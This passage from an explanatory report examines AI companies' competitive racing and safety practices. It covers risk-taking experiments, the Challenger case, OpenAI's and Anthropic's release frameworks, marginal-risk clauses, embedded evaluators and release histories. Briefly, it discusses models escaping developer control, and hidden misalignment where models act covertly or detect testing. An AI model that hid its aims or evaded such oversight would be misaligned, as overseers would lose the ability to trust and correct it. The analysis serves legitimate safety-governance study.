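| 90% | 59 / 12.2 | 5.4 / 6.8 |

With the 90% cap, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 14 pence each, and two who always choose Safe can expect £1.18. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some of these choices may have been shrewd, because a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats an always-Safe rival by half a step, with only about a 10% risk of losing the winnings in a nine-round race. But this strategy can't explain so many Unsafe choices.

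The group with the 10% cap did choose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, and allowed for paired players influencing each other, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

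### Copying a rival, and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han found the more interesting results in exploratory analyses, which they ran after their planned tests had failed. They analyzed 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (a coefficient of 0.607). For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that corresponds to a chance of about 65%.

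One company's carelessness may be spreading to another, but the payoffs in the table may also explain this pattern. With the two higher caps, a player earns more by doing whatever the rival does, so even a calm player would copy a reckless rival.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to use the kind of statistical model that gives each pair its own baseline. In such a model, the odds rise only by a factor of about 1.3, and the result just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Pairs that played Unsafe a lot throughout may account for some of the larger figure. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the results are associations, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

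The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (−0.296, p = 0.048). The effect is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round (−0.238, p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, and leaders become slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. So at best, falling behind made people less careful only when both players had just chosen Safe.

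Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players copy successful strategies, and it reproduces the rough pattern across the three caps. This match adds little evidence, because they chose the strategies after seeing how people had played and adjusted the model to fit.

The game leaves out several important features of a real release. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk, so nobody can profit by putting outsiders in danger. The players decide alone, within two minutes, and have no safety team, lawyers or board to answer to. They aren't experts, and the prize is £2. Losers are exempt from setbacks, so a player can stay safe by coming second, which isn't true of a company that releases a dangerous model a month after its rival.

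The experiment's biggest limitation for studying competitive pressure is that every player had a rival. Without a group that played alone, it can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Checking less to finish first

In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) included people who played without a rival. They were interested in scientists who rush to publish, but their game also resembles a company's decision about when to stop testing. Each player saw a grid of 25 covered tiles, uncovered tiles one at a time, and guessed whether yellow or blue was more common. A right guess earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. Uncovering more tiles made a right guess more likely but took longer.

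Some of the 260 students played for 20 minutes without a competitor. The others competed against the recorded performance of an earlier player, and scored nothing on a grid if that player had guessed it correctly first. Competing students uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were about 7 percentage points less likely to guess correctly. Tiokhin and Derex had predicted both effects, and the journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data, so this is stronger evidence than the exploratory results from the AI race.

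Competition might also make people work harder, which would let them finish sooner without checking less. To test this, Tiokhin and Derex had half the students solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. Students with a rival solved the problems no faster than those without one, but uncovered about three fewer tiles. Other experimenters have found that competition raises effort. Tiokhin and Derex cautiously suggest that their students had an easier way to win by guessing sooner. If so, a company whose staff are already working hard may find it easier to shorten the tests than to run them faster.

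Hurrying was a reasonable choice for the students, since Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that those who hurried earned less per minute than the others. A wrong guess lost a student one point and harmed nobody else. The experiment therefore shows that people check less when a rival may beat them to the answer, but not whether they would do so if a mistake could injure someone.

### Do leaders or followers push harder?

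Economists have run laboratory versions of patent races, in which players spend money on research and the first to reach a target wins. The results don't fit easily with the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) found that leaders invested no more than followers who weren't far behind, and that the theory he tested mostly failed to predict how investment changed with the gap between players. In the more recent *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, effort was highest when the players were level, lower among leaders and lowest among followers.

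However, putting in more effort is different from taking more risk. A follower in a patent race has to pay for every attempt to catch up, so giving up saves money. In the AI race game, Unsafe development costs nothing at first and pays more, so a follower has a strong incentive to try it. The same person might therefore quit the patent race but gamble in the AI race. For AI companies, the important factor may be how little a company that is behind has to spend to gain time by dropping precautions.

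Research on contests in general has similar findings, with many exceptions. According to a short review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often take more risk when it improves their ranking, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect also varies with the rules, the person's gender and whether they have won or lost before.

### War games and the view from inside companies

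Role-playing games can include governments, secrecy and negotiation, which a tile game can't. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play countries and technology companies developing ever more powerful AI. At least 39 sessions included some players who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to, and four sessions were for AI companies.

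The teams playing companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it lower priority in their own plans. When teams agreed to slow down, they had trouble trusting each other, and deception was common.

These results are best read as experienced observers' impressions. The three people who supplied them had helped design the game, ran the sessions and decided what happened when players tried something the rules didn't cover. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in early, so the racing itself is not very informative. The difference between what teams told governments and what they planned in private is more informative, because the players seem to have come up with it themselves.

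People who work at AI companies say they face competitive pressure. In July 2026, staff from several of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic as saying that staff there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

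These people know the pressure first-hand, but they also have a reason to describe their own speed as something that rivals force on them. Their statements are good evidence of what they believe, but they don't show how many weeks of testing a company gave up, or whether it would have spent those weeks on testing if it had no competitors. Their beliefs still matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model of mutual restraint, at some levels of risk companies race only because each expects the others to.

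### Getting away with it

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often treat a near miss as a success rather than a warning. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both.

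Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, students planned a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of possible wheel damage. The two groups' instructions, shown in an online supplement, were the same except that one group's included a paragraph describing earlier near misses. Across these experiments, people told about near misses were more willing to choose the riskier option.

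After near misses, people felt safer about the same chance of failure, even if their estimate of that chance hadn't fallen. This is a problem for any company that relies on a written risk estimate to keep it careful, because its managers could take more risks without changing the estimate.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin reported in 2012 that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, according to an abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened can make them more careful.

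That helps to explain why evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina, and researchers wondered whether people there would then ignore warnings about the next one, Fran. They found no sign of this. In a survey of Irish agricultural students, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, those who had had a close call in the past year tended to see farm work as more dangerous. (That is only a correlation, and students with close calls may simply work on more dangerous farms.)

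A student whom a bull has just missed probably doesn't see that as a success, but someone who reads that an earlier mission returned with a damaged part may well see the mission as one. People in charge of an AI release are usually more like the person reading about the mission, since they tend to learn about a failed safeguard from a report, and the product may have been selling well in the meantime. None of these near-miss experiments involved a rival, so they can't show whether competition makes the effect stronger.

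### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The best-known account of an organization growing used to a danger is a case study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F. They warned that cold weather threatened the O-rings, the rubber seals that keep hot gas from escaping between the booster sections. The company's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

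The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had a clear procedure for decisions before the Challenger disaster and consistently followed it. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule, but she told Columbia Magazine that the records showed "something completely different" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Engineers examined the O-rings after each flight, worked out what had gone wrong and made a repair. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the damage came to seem an acceptable risk.

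Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, calls this the "normalization of deviance". People depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The next departure then looks small, even if it would have alarmed everyone at the start. This can happen without anyone deciding to be reckless. By the eve of the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to persuade managers that flying was unsafe, and they didn't have enough data to do it. Miles Brundage similarly worried that OpenAI would come to demand overwhelming evidence of danger before acting.

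Schedule pressure only partly explains the decision to launch Challenger. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of the book, lists two other causes, which removing the deadline would not have fixed: knowledge stayed within separate, rather secretive groups, and people played down or explained away unwelcome test results.

A case study can show in detail how a process like this works, but not how common it is. Vaughan was looking for an organization that had broken rules, and the one she studied had suffered a disaster. Other organizations may accept small departures from their rules for decades without a disaster, and some departures are reasonable corrections to a rule that was too strict. A single launch also cannot show how much the schedule mattered compared with the other causes.

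A second case came in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return, killing another seven people. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), foam had hit the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without causing a disaster. That record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each strike had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, it would survive seven in a row 48% of the time. The official investigation reached conclusions much like Vaughan's, but she served on the board, so it isn't fully independent support for her theory.

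Dillon, Madsen and colleagues later studied NASA's records of problems on unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News reports that NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the importance of the project. The researchers couldn't assign leaders to missions at random, so something else may explain the result. Even so, it suggests that competition could do damage even if no one skips a test, because staff whose leaders talk mostly about beating a rival may record a near miss as a success.

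## What companies' written rules say about when to release

AI companies publish rules for releasing dangerous models, partly to settle the hard questions before a deadline is close. Most of these rules follow a pattern that METR proposed. A company lists a few dangerous abilities and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards. It tests each new model, and if the model has reached a threshold, the company must be satisfied with its safeguards before release. Following a clear procedure doesn't guarantee safety, since NASA followed one before the Challenger disaster. How well such rules work under pressure depends on how much they leave to judgment and what they let a company do when a rival goes ahead.

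### OpenAI's two rulebooks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

The two frameworks set different thresholds for harm. The governance framework covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would count under the first definition but not the second. OpenAI says it chose the higher threshold to give the worst risks enough attention,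 and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

The *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of ability, each with two thresholds. In shortened form, they are:

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
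| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security holes | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research |

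If a model reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI needs strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. If the model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

The governance framework has three tiers of its own. For biological and cyber risks, Tier 2 closely matches High and Tier 3 closely matches Critical. The framework also covers manipulation and loss of control over a model, though OpenAI calls most of its work on these exploratory. But it does not require OpenAI to halt development at Tier 3.

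In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. The company had expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any model reached that threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. The same report put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is a real handicap against a rival that doesn't monitor as closely.

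### How OpenAI approves a release

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a model goes through these steps:

1. Staff check whether the rules apply. They cover every frontier model meant for outside use, much more capable agents that only employees will use, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights.
2. Staff run automated tests with warning levels that they have set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best software tools available, since an attacker would try to get the most out of it too. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
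3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.
4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
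5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

In both documents, OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that fails a task today may manage it next year with better prompts or tools, even though its weights haven't changed. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold, whereas managers expected the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger to prove that launching was unsafe.

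The later steps are vaguer. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and residual risk has to fall within "acceptable levels" with "appropriate safety margins", but OpenAI publishes no number for any of these. Two honest people could read the same report and disagree about whether it meets the standard, so a company in a hurry can choose the reading that allows release without breaking a rule.

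The advisory group also has limited independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair and can make decisions without it. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. The board's committee may review decisions but doesn't have to approve each one.

The group has to consider the model's ability, the threat, the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It doesn't have to consider benefits to users. The chief executive can then accept any residual risk, and the rules don't specify what may justify doing so. If the value of a release or the fear of losing customers affects the outcome, it probably does so at this last step, which has the least guidance.

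### Rules at other companies

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which the company revised twice in 2025, sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". Before general release of a model that has reached one, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the model is safe enough for the planned use, and an internal governance body must then find it adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind also said that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

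Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, starts from particular catastrophes. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry one out, Meta stops development. A model that only does what existing tools can do doesn't meet this test. If a model would help significantly without enabling the catastrophe, Meta keeps it in-house. Meta says it considers benefits along with risks. OpenAI acknowledges that this framework partly inspired its own criteria for which abilities to track.

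The *Risk Management Framework* that xAI published in August 2025, before it became SpaceX's AI division, is unusual in giving numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a particular honesty test. Outsiders can check numbers more easily than wording such as "sufficiently minimize", but the honesty limit would still allow a model that lies 49% of the time on the test. The company also said that a release with a high risk of misuse in cyberattacks could be worthwhile if it helped defenders more than attackers.

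The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese lab that trains its own models, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings. So this basic design isn't limited to American companies, though developers may set their lines in different places.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

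OpenAI may lower its requirements for a kind of ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has released a model with High or Critical abilities of that kind and weak safeguards. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also say publicly that it is making the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to back this up.

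The argument behind the clause is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to the existing risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's unguarded model creates a 10% chance of a disaster each year. If OpenAI then releases a similar model with weaker safeguards than it had planned, the chance might rise only to 10.5%, because most people who would misuse the new model could already misuse the old one. Keeping the stronger safeguards would prevent little harm, while legitimate users would face more refusals and some would switch to the less careful company.

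The obvious objection is that every company can reason this way. If five companies each add half a percentage point, the risk rises from 10% to 12.5%, even though none of them would call its own contribution meaningful. Each release also becomes part of the baseline against which the next company measures the risk its own release adds.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival partly guards against a race to lower safety standards, since two companies that both follow it can't take turns undercutting each other. The industry could still drift down to just above the standard of its least careful member. If that member has published its model's weights, the low standard is permanent because the weights can't be recalled.

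The argument also works for only some kinds of harm. An attacker needs only one model and will pick the least guarded, so releasing a second may add little risk. The argument fails for models that escape their developer's control, because a rival's dangerous model doesn't make a company's own any safer. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster this way, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%, almost double. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these kinds of harm, and it also covers AI self-improvement.

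OpenAI also compares its models with existing tools in two ways. For biology, it measures how much more a model helps than the tools available in 2021. If that date moved forward with every rival's release, no model would ever seem to add much. But when the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' current models. A rival's release can therefore influence the decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause, and in that case the clause's duty to admit the change publicly doesn't apply.

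A lab that holds back alone may still reduce risk. In Gan's model, a lab that did so achieved about a quarter of the reduction that labs achieved by holding back together.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

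Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, still required safeguards before the release of a model with dangerous abilities, but a footnote widened the exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

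In February 2026, Anthropic made the behavior of rivals, previously covered in a footnote, central to its policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the company dropped the pause commitment entirely. Anthropic argued that some of its promises made sense only if other companies matched them, and that falling behind would be bad for safety. It turned some measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft. It did not lower any safeguards already in place.

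Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The remaining promise to delay applies only when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It therefore lapses in a close race, when the pressure to rush is greater and the promise would matter most.

Anthropic added other commitments in exchange. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. It also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and it can adopt them at similar cost. This promise has the opposite effect to the marginal-risk clause, because a careful rival raises Anthropic's standard. However, the cost condition excludes the expensive safeguards that companies are most tempted to skip.

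GovAI's first reaction to the new version was "rather negative". A less obvious drawback of the change is that a firm promise to pause, if believed, could have given rivals the confidence they need to slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Four smaller revisions followed, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, from July, as current. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's shareholders, request outside review of a Risk Report, and the trust must approve the reviewers. The company has also changed some of its thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new ones for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

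Anthropic's written commitments were a poor guide to what it did next. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it temporarily stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety work could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### Safety cases before training and wider use

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. This requirement would apply long before release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unfamiliar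 behavior. By November, OpenAI also required a review each time a model moved from research to staff use, and another when it moved from staff use to release.

The August Risk Report gives an example of such an argument. In the part on misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic breaks the case into claims, each with its own evidence. One claim is that it is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that nobody has noticed. Another is that if a model did have this problem, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

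Anthropic's wording does not specify the probabilities, but made-up numbers can show how the claims combine. If the chance of hidden misalignment is 2%, and the company would prevent the resulting catastrophe 60% of the time, the remaining risk is 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. Separating the claims this way is useful because a critic can dispute one number without disputing the whole conclusion.

It can also give false comfort, because one mistake may undermine several claims at once. Anthropic lists as limitations of the report that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and may notice that they are being tested more often than it believes. Either would make hidden misalignment more likely and harder to stop. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review can help find gaps in the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude can be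 trusted.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

When a company writes and judges its own safety case, someone else needs to check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's head, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether staff follow the company's rules, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Fudenberg and Koh suggested a similar arrangement to keep companies from racing in secret.

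OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols cover a secure workplace on site, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, and when the assessors may publish.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI acted voluntarily. But he argued that the program falls well short of the access Altman had promised in September. The difference matters because an assessor studying an agreed question may never learn of a problem that the company didn't think to mention.

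### Waiting periods

Some proposals would rely partly on a fixed waiting period instead of the company's judgment. Patel reports that Amodei wants a law that would stop a company from using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one until 60 to 90 days had passed. The wait could later become much longer.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed version. During training, a developer would regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and file a digital fingerprint of each with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one checkpoint, for example if a repaired model could stop the damage another was causing.

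The fingerprint stops a company from testing one model and then using another. A fixed minimum wait also removes much of the reward for finishing the tests early, as students with a rival did in Tiokhin and Derex's tile game. Developers could keep training the model during the wait, partly because banning this would encourage them to save fewer checkpoints for testing. They could therefore keep fixing the model, unlike in Qi's compulsory freeze, but a changed version would need a new wait.

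The delay doesn't ensure that the tests are good, since a company could run weak ones for 90 days. A company that adopted the delay alone would also be at a serious disadvantage, because its rivals could use their new models for research throughout that time.

### Proposals to bind every company

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is an early plan for joint action. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once the safety measures they had agreed on were in place. This addresses the central problem of the marginal-risk clause, because a danger found at one company would lead the others to pause instead of giving them a reason to continue. But competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they develop. Amodei likewise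 says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier development in general. He opposes stopping altogether because he thinks it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Anthropic is also working on its own policy on the pace of development, which it plans to finish by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

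Amodei believes that competition can improve safety even without a law. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then "become much more interested". This is plausible because researchers are scarce, but it works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy easily.

OpenAI's proposal is more flexible. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but it doesn't specify where the limit should be or what would count as passing.

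OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Lower scores are better, and a company can calculate them with little computation at any point in training.

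A limit on perplexity could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would then be free to speed up the part of training where models learn to act on their own, which a safety limit should not encourage.

### Which rules are binding

Most of these promises are voluntary. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from autumn 2026, involved the government, and Amodei says the accord advocated steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. OpenAI says its own program fulfills its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz's remark that nobody was forcing OpenAI suggests that the accord relies more on reputation than on enforcement.

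Amodei's five principles would need legislation. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that bills have largely stalled in Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and may try again, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine those that don't follow theirs. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both California's rules and the EU's.

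These laws mostly hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves. OpenAI's requirement to halt at the Critical threshold is in its *Preparedness Framework*, not in the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI can also change the document for regulators if it publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

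## What companies released, limited or held back

A company's release decisions are better evidence of how it weighs safety against speed than its written rules, because it can rewrite the rules. Race models predict that a company with close rivals will release early, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader slows down even if its rivals don't, provided the danger is great enough. Since 2022, companies have sometimes released early and sometimes slowed down unilaterally.

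### The rush after ChatGPT

Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to a 2024 report in Time magazine, Anthropic held it back to test it further and to avoid starting a race. Google let only a limited number of outsiders try its chatbot, LaMDA. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Google executives had told staff the company was being cautious because it had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot got things wrong.

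OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. On February 6, 2023, Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard. The next day, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, built on OpenAI's technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made [Google] dance".

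The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the company from launching its chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. At Microsoft, the executive Sam Schillace had written in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Both companies limited access at first, but Bing still produced threatening messages for some of its first users.

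Google's change of mind is strong evidence for the race models because it offers a before-and-after comparison. Google's chatbot technology made things up in December and still did in February, but in the meantime a rival had gained millions of users. However, Google had also learned that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, so it may have lowered its estimate of the risk to its reputation.

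### From months of testing to days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. (Some people were using it sooner, because the new Bing was already running on a version of GPT-4 in February.)

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. Some testers of o3, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, had less than a week. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that OpenAI was hurrying to keep its competitive edge. Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong models in the previous few months.

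OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Both accounts could be true. A computer can run a known test on a new model in hours, and a six-month testing period has no value in itself. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Automation speeds up that kind of work less, because it relies on people trying things until something unexpected happens.

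Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and testers who wanted more time were probably the most likely to talk. But METR, which tested o3 before its release, said publicly that it had relatively little time to do so. Nobody can say whether a longer test would have changed the decision to release the model.

### Claude Mythos and the government

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model called Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Axios reported that some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic shared the model only with selected partners, to give defenders a head start. Its rival OpenAI was not far behind, having released its first model with a High rating for cybersecurity in February.

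Amodei wrote in June that Mythos had proved AI models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". The US government evidently shared this view. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An executive order that month had said that early government access to new models was voluntary and that the order did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

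The withdrawal and GPT-5.6's limited start reveal little about what companies would choose for themselves, but they show that a government can reverse a hosted release quickly, within 19 days in both directions. They may also discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities. Anthropic looked hard for them, published what it found, and soon had two products off the market. Companies that expect disclosure to bring restrictions have a reason to test less, because they would then have less to disclose.

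### The staff letter

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios. In it, they said that no company could slow down alone. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the letter, compared AI that rapidly improves itself to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

The letter's signatories wanted the work on tools for slowing AI development to be international, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, but they weren't asking anyone to slow down that month. Sam Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter wasn't purely a message from worried staff to their employers. A company that wants its rivals to face the same limits has its own reasons to support such a letter.

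Within weeks, OpenAI was slowing down without any agreement.

### Astra

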